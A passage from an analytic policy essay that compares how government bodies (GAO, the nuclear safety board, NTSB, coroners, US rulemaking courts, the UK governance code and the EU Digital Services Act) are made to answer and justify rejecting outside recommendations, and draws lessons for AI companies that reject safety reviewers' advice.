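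Agencies have complied unevenly with the 2019 Act. In a 2023 review of 24 agencies, GAO found that 20 generally included both of the elements it checked. The level of detail varied, possibly because the requirements confused agencies, and OMB had given them no direction on how to report unimplemented recommendations. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, applied a stricter test and found that few agencies fully complied three years after the Act took effect. So most agencies produce the list, but readers can't count on finding a proper justification for each refusal.

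Neither review measured whether the Act made agencies accept more advice, and GAO's rate gives no sign that it did. The 70% for 2024 covers recommendations from fiscal year 2020, the first full fiscal year after the Act became law, and is lower than the rate for recommendations that predate the Act. Other things changed too, and a pandemic disrupted most agencies' plans, so the drop doesn't show that the Act failed. But these figures don't support the argument that AI companies would take more advice if they had to justify each refusal.

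### The dismissals of 2025

All these duties depend on someone independent making the recommendations. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of about 17 agencies by email, citing changing priorities. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and substantive reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, reasoning that the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. Congress had written the rule to protect inspectors general by making the president explain a dismissal. But the rule could have delayed him by only 30 days, and when he gave no explanation, the court had no lasting remedy.

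The public register, Oversight.gov, was also vulnerable. In October 2025 OMB withheld money from the council that inspectors general share, and the site went offline, along with several offices' own websites, until OMB released some of the funds. A company that paid for and hosted its own register of rejected safety recommendations could take it offline with less public notice.

The Department of Energy's inspector general was among those Trump dismissed in January 2025, but the office's routine reporting continued. An assistant inspector general "Performing the Duties of the Inspector General" signed the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the six months to March 2026. An acting official who can lose the role at any time has more reason to avoid a fight with the department's leaders. But a published report doesn't show which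 recommendations the office decided not to make, so the share of recommendations implemented won't reveal any resulting damage.

### A board that can recommend but not order

The Energy Department's second outside critic, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), oversees safety at about 100 facilities where the department and its contractors build and maintain nuclear weapons or deal with the waste. Congress created it in 1988, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had eroded public trust and lawmakers doubted that the department could police itself. Sosson (2026) notes in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that the Secretary of Energy both runs and regulates these sites. An AI company that writes and enforces its own safety framework is in a similar position.

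The board cannot make rules or impose fines. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), Congress instead tried to make the board's advice hard to ignore. The president nominates and the Senate confirms five experts in nuclear safety, no more than three of them from one party. The department must give them and their staff of about 110 "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever they consider necessary.

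The board sends the Secretary a draft of each formal recommendation and considers the reply. It then publishes the final version for public comment, and the Secretary must accept or reject it in writing. If the Secretary rejects any part of it, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish it with the reasoning in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and send it to six congressional committees. This is probably the closest arrangement in American government to what supporters of publication want from AI companies.

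### The dispute over Recommendation 2020-1

In August 2018 the department proposed changing its main nuclear safety regulation. Contractors who run a nuclear facility must keep an analysis of what could go wrong there and what controls would prevent it. They updated the analysis every year, and the department approved each update. The department wanted to drop the yearly approval because contractors already needed permission for any change that went beyond the approved analysis.

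The board objected and sent the department a draft recommendation. After reading the department's December 2019 reply, it removed one part and strengthened others, according to a draft letter by DNFSB (2020). It issued Recommendation 2020-1 on 21 February 2020. In the 11 remaining parts, the board asked the department to keep the yearly approval while finding out why the process worked badly, to plan for ageing buildings and equipment, and to make several pieces of optional guidance mandatory.

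Dan Brouillette, then the Energy Secretary, took a 45-day extension and replied on 11 June. He partially accepted three parts and rejected eight. The reply from the Department of Energy (2020) gives a reason for every rejection, as the law requires, but the reasons don't fit together well. The department rejected five parts because it was already considering those subjects in its pending change to the regulation, and the other three because their subjects were outside the scope of that change. OpenAI also cited scope in one of its replies to the gpt-oss reviewers.

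The department also defended dropping the yearly approval with an argument that an engineer could assess. It wrote that the existing rule in effect made contractors submit the same changes for approval twice, and that the separate procedure for new hazards would still catch anything important. A year later, DNFSB (2021) answered publicly that small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has reviewed as a whole. Contractors discovered possible gaps in their analyses many times a year, which suggested that routine reviews were worth having. The board also complained that the department had never properly analysed the problems it was trying to solve by dropping the approval.

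By then the department had already published the final regulation in October 2020 without the yearly approval, which was the main point in dispute. The board's objection was on the public record at the time, but that did not stop the decision that had prompted the recommendation.

The board reaffirmed a revised version, now in 13 parts, on 1 June 2021. Jennifer Granholm had replaced Brouillette after the change of administration. She took 99 days rather than 30, and then accepted the whole recommendation. The change is smaller than it looks, as a comparison of the two replies shows:

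| What the board wanted | Reply in June 2020 | Reply in September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why the yearly safety updates worked badly | Rejected, because the pending regulation covered the subject | Accepted as an independent review, without agreeing that there was a safety problem |
| Write "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection, into the regulation | Rejected, but the department would study whether to propose a change | Accepted, but the department would study whether to propose a change |
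| Manage ageing buildings and equipment systematically | Partially accepted | Accepted, though not every upgrade was likely to get funding |

On defence in depth, the department promised the same study when it rejected the recommendation and when it accepted it. American law did limit what Granholm could promise, because an agency can't commit to the outcome of a rule before it has consulted the public. But her report to Congress, the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021), also repeats that the existing rules gave adequate protection. In October, the board thanked her for accepting the recommendation but wrote that some of her responses "do not fully embrace" what it had asked for (DNFSB, 2021).

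The acceptance still led to work that the rejection had ruled out. The Department of Energy's public page, *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2024), lists every letter in the dispute. The department delivered an implementation plan in June 2022, 28 months after the board issued the recommendation. It then delivered the study of possible rule changes in March 2023, a comparison of ways to manage ageing equipment that September, and the independent review in December. The last letter on the page is from June 2024.

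The deliveries later stopped. In July 2026 the board told Congress that during the first half of the year the department had met none of the outstanding commitments in its plans for open recommendations, including this one.

In an earlier dispute, by contrast, the department rejected the board's recommendation, then rejected it again after the board reaffirmed it. The board had warned in 2019 that an accident at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons, could give many people doses high enough to cause radiation sickness or death. The department maintained that workers and the public already had adequate protection, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Again Rejects DNFSB Tritium Recommendation*.

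In October 2023 the board told the department to report every year on its safety improvements at the tritium facilities, and explicitly gave the rejection as its reason. This is a good use of a rejected recommendation because the department kept its decision but had to go on showing that the risk was under control. An AI company that refused to retrain a filter could likewise be required to report every quarter how often its account monitoring had caught the pattern. The arrangement lasts only as long as the reports keep arriving, and the report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

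### The board in 2026

The board needs three members for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. Patricia Lee has been its only member since October of that year. After a year without a quorum, the board can offer only what GAO calls "non-binding advice". The phrase is slightly misleading, since the Secretary could always refuse the board's formal recommendations but had to answer them in public. The board lost the power to issue such recommendations in January 2026, and it last issued one in January 2024.

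The department's cooperation deteriorated over the same period. In July 2025 DNFSB (2025) told Congress it had no refusals of access to report. Energy officials told GAO that summer that the board's vacancies didn't affect their day-to-day dealings with it. By April 2026 some of the department's career officials were citing the board's lack of a quorum as the reason for not answering its requests, according to a letter from DNFSB (2026) to the Secretary, Chris Wright. The board replied that the law requires cooperation whether or not it has a quorum. It asked for an explanation within 30 days and didn't get one.

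In July, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and described its difficulties with access as the most significant in its history. It had been unable to review the safety of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear explosives and a stray current from a tester could be very dangerous. Officials had also stopped sending the board a weekly report from another site because it contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information. That phrase comes from the privilege that protects frank advice from freedom of information requests, but officials used it to withhold information from a body whose job is to give advice. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada.

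The public has also lost information. The board used to post weekly or monthly reports on each site but has suspended many of its regular publications, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

This episode is weak evidence that the department stopped listening because its duty to answer lapsed. The timing doesn't quite fit, since the board lost its quorum a year before it lost the power to make formal recommendations, and the unmet requests began to pile up between those two events, in October 2025. The department was also rewriting its safety rules and increasing weapons production, which gave it other reasons to want less scrutiny. And it still had a legal duty to provide many of the reports it failed to deliver. The episode does show that a legal duty to answer has little effect if nobody enforces it. The board can report a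 refusal to Congress, and has done so, but that only helps if Congress cares.

### Transport accidents and coroners' reports

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in the air, at sea, and on roads, railways and pipelines, but it can't order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the Secretary to reply within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal. Companies and state governments have no such duty, but the board also publishes its recommendations to them and follows up.

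The best feature of the National Transportation Safety Board's system is that the board grades the replies itself. It might label a recommendation "Open – Acceptable Response" while the recipient works on it, or "Open – Unacceptable Response" if the recipient refuses or offers too little. When the board gives up, it can close the recommendation as "Closed – Unacceptable Action". If it accepts a different solution to the same problem, it can use "Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action". Under Circular A-50, by contrast, an agency's own official can declare a dispute resolved, much as the British government declared the Grenfell recommendation on public records complete. Recipients can't hide a refusal this way when the reviewer controls the label.

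The transportation board reports that recipients have acted favourably on roughly four in five of its recommendations since 1967. Some of these successes came slowly. After two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board called for automatic systems that could stop a train when the driver made a mistake. It repeated the call for decades and put it on its published list of most wanted improvements, but railways objected to the cost. In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress made the systems compulsory the following month, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The long public record gave legislators a solution to adopt as soon as they wanted one, but almost 40 years of publicity had not persuaded the railways to install the systems across their networks.

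In another case the refusal was probably right. The board wanted airlines to put children under two in their own safety seats instead of on a parent's lap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused, reasoning that parents would have to buy another ticket, some would drive instead, and more children would die because driving is much more dangerous than flying. The board disputed the link between ticket prices and driving. Because the FAA had published its reasoning, other researchers could check it. Newman, Johnston and Grossman calculated in 2003 that safety seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, and that the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than roughly 5 to 10% of the families switched to cars. A tally would record only a rejected safety recommendation about infants, which would make the refusal look worse than it probably was.

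England and Wales have a weaker arrangement. A coroner who investigates a death and sees a risk of more deaths must send a report to someone with the power to reduce that risk, such as a hospital or a minister. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it will do, with a timetable, or explain why it will do nothing. The coroner can describe the danger but not prescribe a remedy. The recipient faces no penalty for ignoring the report, and because the coroner's job ends with the inquest, the coroner has no power to check whether the recipient did what it promised.

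Georgia Richards, an epidemiologist who set up the Preventable Deaths Tracker to collect these reports, and her colleagues have found that a large share of the expected replies are missing from the public record, more than half for some types of death. Some recipients may have sent replies that never reached the judiciary's website, and others may have fixed the problem without writing back. But a bereaved family can't tell these cases from neglect. The Chief Coroner's list of those who haven't responded is a sensible and very inexpensive way to address this.

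### What a high acceptance rate proves

GAO's 70% and the transportation board's four in five are much weaker evidence that public recommendations work than they seem to be, because the reviewers choose what to recommend.

Suppose a reviewer has 100 possible recommendations for an agency, 60 of them cheap and 40 expensive. The agency accepts 90% of cheap ones and 20% of expensive ones. One reviewer asks for everything. Another leaves out 30 of the expensive ones because she expects a refusal:

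| Reviewer | Recommendations made | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for everything | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| Leaves out 30 expensive ones | 70 | 56 | 80% |

The second reviewer has the better acceptance rate, but the agency ends up with fewer safeguards. Judging an AI company's safety staff by how much of their advice executives accept would produce the same behaviour. A company could also get this result by choosing agreeable reviewers, as critics suspect companies do with the auditors they pay.

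Reviewers do adjust their requests after agencies comment on drafts. The nuclear board dropped part of Recommendation 2020-1 after the department commented, and agencies also comment on GAO's drafts before publication. Sometimes the reviewer has learned that she was wrong, which is what the comment period is for. The published rate covers only the recommendations that remained after comment. It also includes things the agency would have done anyway, since a manager loses nothing by agreeing to a plan he already had. And it includes acceptances that promise no more than an earlier rejection did, like Granholm's on defence in depth.

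Even where advice did change a decision, publicity may not have been the cause. GAO works for the legislature that sets agencies' budgets, so officials who ignore its advice may have to explain themselves to the people who fund their agencies. An AI company has no equivalent, unless its investors or large customers take on the role. Coroners' reports are also public, but coroners don't work for whoever funds the recipients, and many of their reports go unanswered. This suggests that control over budgets made the difference, though some reports may go unanswered because coroners write to thousands of different bodies, including small ones with nobody whose job is to reply.

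GAO's study of the nuclear board gives a more direct hint about another cause, persistent follow-up. The board has itself received 41 recommendations about its management. GAO and the board's inspector general, who both check on progress, made 26, and GAO counted all of them as fully addressed. The National Academy of Public Administration, which the board hired for a single assessment and which doesn't follow up, made the other 15, and the board fully addressed ten of those. Some of the academy's recommendations were harder to carry out, such as filling vacant seats, which only the president and the Senate can do. Still, all three sets of recommendations were public, so publication can't explain the difference, but follow-up might.

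The best evidence that a duty to answer changes decisions would be an official who rejected a recommendation, had to answer again, and changed the decision when nothing else had changed. Neither dispute at the Energy Department provides that evidence. On tritium, the same administration refused both times. On Recommendation 2020-1, one administration refused and the next accepted. Two cases are limited evidence, but in both the second answer depended more on who was in office than on the duty to answer.

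## Does having to give reasons produce real reasons? Public comments and comply-or-explain rules

In 2020 the Energy Department gave the nuclear board a reason for every piece of advice it rejected, as the law required. The board thought the reasons were poor but could only say so. By contrast, people harmed by a federal regulation can ask judges to examine the agency's reasons, and the judges can suspend the regulation or send it back to the agency if the reasons are inadequate. British listed companies must also give reasons when they depart from a code of good governance, but no judge or regulator decides whether those reasons are good enough. Both systems are decades old, so there is plenty of evidence about the kind of reasons each produces.

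### The duty to answer comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how US agencies make regulations, which lawyers call rules. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from the public, considers them and then issues the final rule. Section 553(c) requires the agency to include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but doesn't require it to reply to the comments.

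Judges added that part, as Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, wrote that the statement should show which major policy issues had come up and why the agency reacted to them as it did. In 1977 another appeals court applied the idea to a Food and Drug Administration rule that set heating requirements for all smoked fish. Producers had commented that the requirements would make smoked whitefish impossible to sell, and the agency never answered. The court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish producer, reasoning that an agency that leaves a vital objection unanswered has not decided rationally. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court went further and described the reply as a procedural duty under the Act itself.

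The duty covers only "significant" comments. Courts usually ask whether the comment is relevant and whether the agency would have to change the rule if it agreed. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. The boundary is uncertain, and in 2021 and 2022 two appeals courts disagreed about the same comment, which a land conservancy had made on a tax rule. One held that the Treasury had answered the comment too briefly. The other held that the comment needed no answer because it hadn't explained its concern. Levin suggests a more practical test, which is whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of the comment.

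Some limit of this kind would suit AI companies too. The evaluator's proposal to delay a release would be significant because accepting it would change the release date, but her correction to a chart label would not be. Levin also quotes the American Bar Association, which argued against giving agencies a fixed checklist of issues to discuss. It reasoned that commenters have every incentive to raise the issues that matter, so a duty to answer comments directs the agency's effort better than a checklist.

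### *Ohio v. EPA*

A 2024 case shows how strictly the Supreme Court can enforce the duty. Wind carries ozone pollution across state borders, and federal law requires each state to limit what it sends to its neighbours. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 23 states had no adequate plan, and proposed a single federal plan for them all. Power plants and factories would have to adopt pollution controls up to the point where further spending would achieve little more.

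Several states thought the EPA had been wrong to reject their plans. If courts agreed, those states would drop out of the federal plan. An industry group, the Air Stewardship Coalition, commented that if the EPA treated the state plans differently, the agency would have to conduct "a new assessment and modeling of contribution". The Supreme Court later read this as a warning that the right level of emissions control might change if fewer states took part.

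The EPA responded by adding a severability clause to the final plan, saying the plan would still apply to the remaining states if any dropped out. It justified the clause by citing public health and companies' need to plan ahead. Court orders then removed 12 of the 23 states, and those 12 accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

In June 2024 the Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, while their case continued (FindLaw, *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the clause proved the EPA knew about the problem, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The agency had said the plan would continue but had not explained why controls chosen for 23 states would still be cost-effective for 11. At the hearing, its lawyer could not say for certain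 that analyzing a single state would have led to the same controls. The EPA had published a much fuller explanation in April, but the Court would not consider it because the agency hadn't given those reasons when it issued the plan.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought that nobody had raised the objection clearly enough to deserve an answer. She read the Coalition's sentence as a complaint that the EPA was acting in the wrong order. The agency had received hundreds of comments and written nearly 1,100 pages of replies. She also thought the plan already showed the answer, because the EPA had calculated the cost of each control from nationwide data. For example, its estimate that fully running one type of power plant equipment cost about $1,600 per ton of pollution removed would stay the same if Arkansas left the plan. Finally, the Clean Air Act lets judges overturn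 a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without the error.

Barrett seems to have been right that the omission made little difference, because in December 2024 the EPA published a formal answer to the comment and left the plan's requirements unchanged. The next administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the plan, but as part of a much wider retreat from pollution rules. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan* also criticises the Court for deciding such cases without full briefing.

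But Gorsuch's standard for an answer is good, whatever its merits in this case. If the executive in the filter case replied that he had noted the evaluator's warning but would release on schedule because customers were relying on it, he would be doing what the majority said the EPA did. His reply would explain the hurry but not why the release was safe.

### When an agency overrules its scientific advisers

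The Clean Air Act imposes a stricter version of this duty, in a setting closer to that of an AI company's safety advisers. The EPA sets national limits on common air pollutants and must consult the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, whose seven members include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of state pollution agencies. The committee's advice isn't binding, but the EPA must explain why if a proposed limit "differs in any important respect" from its recommendations (Clean Air Act, quoted in D.C. Circuit 2002). Congress has already decided that this advice is significant enough to require an answer, so the EPA doesn't have to make that judgment.

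In 2006 the EPA revised its limits on fine particles, which people breathe deep into their lungs. It cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre but left the annual limit at 15. The committee had recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14, and warned that 15 would significantly harm public health, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Air Pollution Decision Threatens Public Health*. The EPA's main reason for keeping 15 was that the daily limit would deal with short bursts of pollution, so the annual limit had to cover only long-term exposure.

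States and environmental groups sued. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the annual limit back to the EPA. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*, the court found that the agency had not adequately explained why its limits were sufficient, given the risks of short-term exposure and the evidence of illness from long-term exposure. The judges could test how the EPA had split protection between the two limits because the committee had already told the agency what was wrong with its approach. Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) noted that the views of advisers and agency staff can carry weight in court even after political appointees overrule them.

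The ruling left the old limit in force while the EPA reconsidered. In December 2012, six years after the committee made its recommendation, the agency lowered the limit to 12, below even the range the committee had recommended. By then a new president had appointed new leaders and scientists had published more studies, so the ruling doesn't fully explain the change.

In 2008 the EPA set the health limit for ozone at 75 parts per billion, although its advisory committee had recommended no more than 70. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit in 2013, partly because the committee had not made clear whether its figure was a scientific finding or a judgement about how cautious to be. The court did send back the companion limit meant to protect crops and other aspects of public welfare, because the EPA had not determined what level of protection was necessary (Justia, *State of Mississippi v. EPA*,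 2013). The first part of the ruling suggests that reviewers benefit from stating their findings as well as their recommendations. If the evaluator writes only that the release should wait a month, the executive can treat her advice as a matter of taste, whereas he would have to address a finding that the filter missed 14 of 20 requests in long conversations.

### Whether the duty slows everything down

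Critics of these requirements say they make agencies slow and timid. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews had burdened rulemaking so much that agencies were turning to less open ways of making policy. Scholars call this ossification. In *Justice Denied*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, McGarity (2013) described how the duty to answer comments adds to the problem. A company that opposes a rule hires lawyers and consultants to attack every detail, and the agency has to answer every attack because a court might return the whole rule over a single point it missed.

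His main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which moved quickly in its early years to limit workers' exposure to asbestos, benzene and other dangerous substances. The agency issued no significant health standard during George W. Bush's presidency. In August 2013 it proposed a rule on silica dust that it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year, but it did not finish the rule until 2016. Delays this long are serious, but the example doesn't show that answering comments caused them, since an administration that wants fewer rules can propose fewer.

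Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested the claim statistically. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, reviewing the study for Jotwell, reports that it covered 14,495 non-routine rules begun between 1988 and 2006. The study compared how long rules took with and without extra procedures, such as review by the White House budget office, allowing for differences in agencies' budgets and for deadlines set by Congress or the courts. Agencies finished most rules well within two years, and all four procedures tested were associated with faster completion. White House review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken about 21 months. Coglianese mentions the possible explanation that agencies pay more attention to rules they know the White House will read.

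This is good evidence against the idea that procedure slows every rule, but much weaker evidence about the duty to answer comments. That duty applies to nearly every rule that goes through public comment, so comparing those rules with one another can't isolate its effect. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) came closer by taking the rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990 and comparing those from before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification had supposedly set in. The evidence for ossification was "mixed and relatively weak", and the department completed most of its rules within a year of proposing them.

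*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) made two strong objections. First, the study measured time only from when the department published a proposal, but much of the work comes earlier because courts expect a proposal to be close to the final rule. A separate study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution found that the agency spent an average of four years on each before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards. Second, most rules are uncontroversial, while Pierce's claim concerns the hundred or so each year with large economic effects, and McGarity limits his own claim to rules with high stakes. Pierce went too far, though, in suggesting that most of the Interior Department's rules actually took six to eight years. He applied the EPA's ratio to rules he had himself described as mostly minor.

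Figures that cover only important rules support a middle position. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took an average of about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's agenda, and almost four years at the EPA. Nobody knows how much of that time agencies spent answering comments.

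A decision to release a powerful AI model resembles contested agency rules more than routine ones, so AI companies have some reason to worry about delay. But agencies are slow mostly because they fear that a court will overturn the rule. Writing a page of reasons would not delay a release by more than a day or two unless somebody could stop the release because the reasons were inadequate. The courts' power to overturn rules makes agencies take their reasons seriously, but it also causes most of the delay, so a disclosure rule can't make companies take their reasons as seriously without causing some delay.

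### What comments change

Agencies do change rules after reading comments, but they make small changes more readily than large ones. In *When Will They Listen*, Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University studied rules that had attracted a lot of public attention. He found that agencies were quite responsive to requests for clarification, less willing to make substantive changes, and least willing to accept challenges to a rule's legal basis.

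Susan Webb Yackee's *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006), a study of 40 less prominent rules from four agencies, found that agencies often moved in the direction commenters wanted, especially when the commenters agreed with one another. Studies like these have trouble separating a comment's influence from other influences, such as a phone call from a member of Congress. They also miss changes that agencies make before the proposal because they anticipate objections. Commenters are also not a cross-section of the public, since industry filed about four-fifths of the comments in the study of 90 EPA rules.

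The volume of comments matters much less than their content. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, many in real people's names without their consent, and one college student had used software to generate more than 7 million against it.

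Agencies handle floods like this by using software to group identical or nearly identical letters, then answering each distinct argument once. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended this approach and suggested that agencies could post one example of each form letter. The law permits this because agencies must respond to significant points, and repeating a point doesn't make it more significant. Steven Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns at the EPA between 2012 and 2016 and found that the agency was less responsive to them than to other comments.

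Language models weaken this defence because they can word the same argument differently every time. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the proposal, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. He then told the government and withdrew them. An agency can still answer such comments if they repeat a few arguments, but it takes more work to establish that they do. An AI company would have this problem if it invited recommendations from the whole public, but not if it answered only a handful of named reviewers.

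### Comply or explain

American agencies answer public comments much less reliably when they don't expect a court to check whether they did. They sometimes put a rule into effect at once and ask for comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* describes 26 such rules on which agencies had requested comments and published no response. One of them, which defined pre-existing conditions for health insurance, drew 4,627 comments. These agencies knew how to answer comments, since they routinely did so for rules they proposed first. According to Levin, the Supreme Court further weakened late comments in 2020, when it rejected the idea that an agency has to show it considered them with an open mind.

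The UK Corporate Governance Code sets standards for the boards of listed companies, for example that at least half of the board should be independent and that the chair should leave after nine years. A company may depart from any of these provisions if it explains why in its annual report, an arrangement known as comply or explain. London's listing rules require the explanation, but shareholders, not courts, are supposed to judge it. If they think it is poor, they can complain, vote against the directors or sell their shares.

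The comply-or-explain approach, which dates from the Cadbury Report of 1992, is sensible. A family firm may have a good reason to keep its founder as chair for a tenth year, and a rigid rule would make no allowance for that. Whether the approach works depends on the explanations companies write.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, followed 245 non-financial companies among the 350 largest on the London market from 1998 to 2004. The share of companies meeting every provision studied rose from about a tenth to more than half. When companies did not comply, they gave no explanation in roughly one in six cases, which broke the system's one firm requirement. In about half of the cases, they gave a general statement that did not mention their own circumstances. Only about a third of departures came with a reason that a shareholder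 could have evaluated. The study attributes this largely to shareholders, who rarely pressed companies for better explanations.

A typical formulaic explanation says that the board considers its present arrangements appropriate for the company. This is almost certainly true, but it would be equally true of any board that had decided not to comply. In a companion study, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the Code for valid, specific reasons performed better than those that complied with everything. This may just be because well-run companies write better explanations, but it suggests that investors who treated every departure as a bad sign, or ignored the explanations, were missing useful information.

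The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the Code, has been trying for years to improve companies' reporting against it. Each year it reviews a sample of about 100 annual reports and publishes examples of good and bad practice. In its 2020 review it complained that companies were treating the Code as a box-ticking exercise, and it found some that claimed full compliance when their own reports showed otherwise. In February 2021 it published guidance, *Improving the Quality of "Comply or Explain" Reporting*, asking companies to describe the background to a departure from the Code, give a convincing rationale, address any risks and say when they intended to comply.

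The share of sampled companies claiming full compliance then fell from more than half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022. The Council welcomed the fall because it preferred companies to admit departures than to claim compliance falsely. Some of the fall may have been due to other causes, such as new provisions on executives' pensions that companies needed time to meet. The quality of explanations remained uneven, and the revised Code that took effect in 2025 again reminds boards to explain departures clearly. The Council's experience suggests that a body that keeps reviewing explanations, even without the power to reject them, can make companies more honest about whether they complied, but that getting them to explain their departures well is harder.

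### Who could test an AI company's reasons

The American and British systems differ in more than the court. American agencies employ staff to write justifications, and British companies may have commercial reasons to be vague. The 26 unanswered rules are a closer comparison because they came from the same government under the same Act. Agencies did not reply when little depended on their replies. The evidence is fairly strong that reasons improve when somebody can test them and send the decision back.

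Nobody now does both for an AI company's refusal of safety advice. An ordinary court has no decision to review, because no law requires the company to justify the refusal. California's SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general might sue over a false published reason. But a reason can be true and still worthless, like the board's view that its arrangements are appropriate. The EU's AI Office is the most plausible candidate among existing regulators because its staff could evaluate a technical argument, but it would first have to learn of the refusal.

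Reviewers are well placed to test a developer's reasons because they know exactly what they asked for. METR did this when it labelled OpenAI's reply on criteria as only partially addressing its request. Reviewers can do it in days, whereas the judges in the fine-particle case took more than two years. But reviewers can't send a decision back as a court can, so they need to be able to take an inadequate answer to someone who can, such as the board committee at OpenAI or, where their approval is required, Anthropic's board and Trust. This process is quicker than litigation and would probably improve reasons more than the UK Code does, though a company's own board is a less independent judge than a federal court.

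Whoever does the testing needs something specific to test. The cases above suggest four marks of an informative reason, and the filter case can illustrate them with invented figures:

| Mark | Formulaic reply | Informative reply |
|---|---|---|
| It answers the point that the reviewer made | "We take biological risks very seriously." | "The filter does miss some requests spread over many messages." |
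| It gives the evidence relied on | "Extensive testing supports our approach." | "Account monitoring caught 47 of 50 such attempts within an hour." |
| It names the alternative adopted | "Existing safeguards are appropriate." | "We will release on schedule, suspend flagged accounts and retrain the filter within 30 days." |
| It states what would change the decision | "We will keep this under review." | "We will withdraw the model if monitoring catches fewer than 45 of 50 in any weekly test." |

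The company would have to keep the first informative reply from the public until it had fixed the filter, but it could show the reply to the reviewer and the board at once. An executive who had actually made the decision on these grounds would not find it difficult to write any of the four. OpenAI's three published reasons in the gpt-oss review had some of these marks, but OpenAI did not say in any of them what result would have changed its mind.

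The fourth mark is the rarest and probably the most useful, because it lets people check the decision later without reopening the whole argument. If monitoring catches 41 attempts in the third week, the evaluator can point to the company's own threshold instead of having to persuade anyone that she was right about the filter. Having to state a threshold also exposes an executive who had none in mind, since he will struggle to write one down.

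An executive can satisfy all four with figures that are wrong or carefully selected. The monitoring team may have chosen 50 easy attempts, and readers of the published reply couldn't tell. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees also seemed precise until METR read the questions. Whoever tests the reason therefore needs to see the 50 attempts, but a company that picks its own reviewers can pick people who won't ask to see them.

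## Can a company avoid embarrassing recommendations by choosing its reviewers?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets companies choose their own reviewers but requires them to explain publicly why they reject the reviewers' advice. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The DSA deals with illegal content, the safety of children and similar risks, not with dangerous AI models as such, but it comes closer than any other law to what supporters of publication want from AI developers. It now covers one of those developers, because the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

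### What the law requires

Under Article 37 of the Act, each of these platforms hires and pays an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* explains that the auditor must recommend specific measures if the opinion isn't "positive". The platform then has a month to write an audit implementation report, which must give its reasons for rejecting any recommendation and describe any alternative it has adopted. Article 42 requires the platform to publish the audit and this report within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential details.

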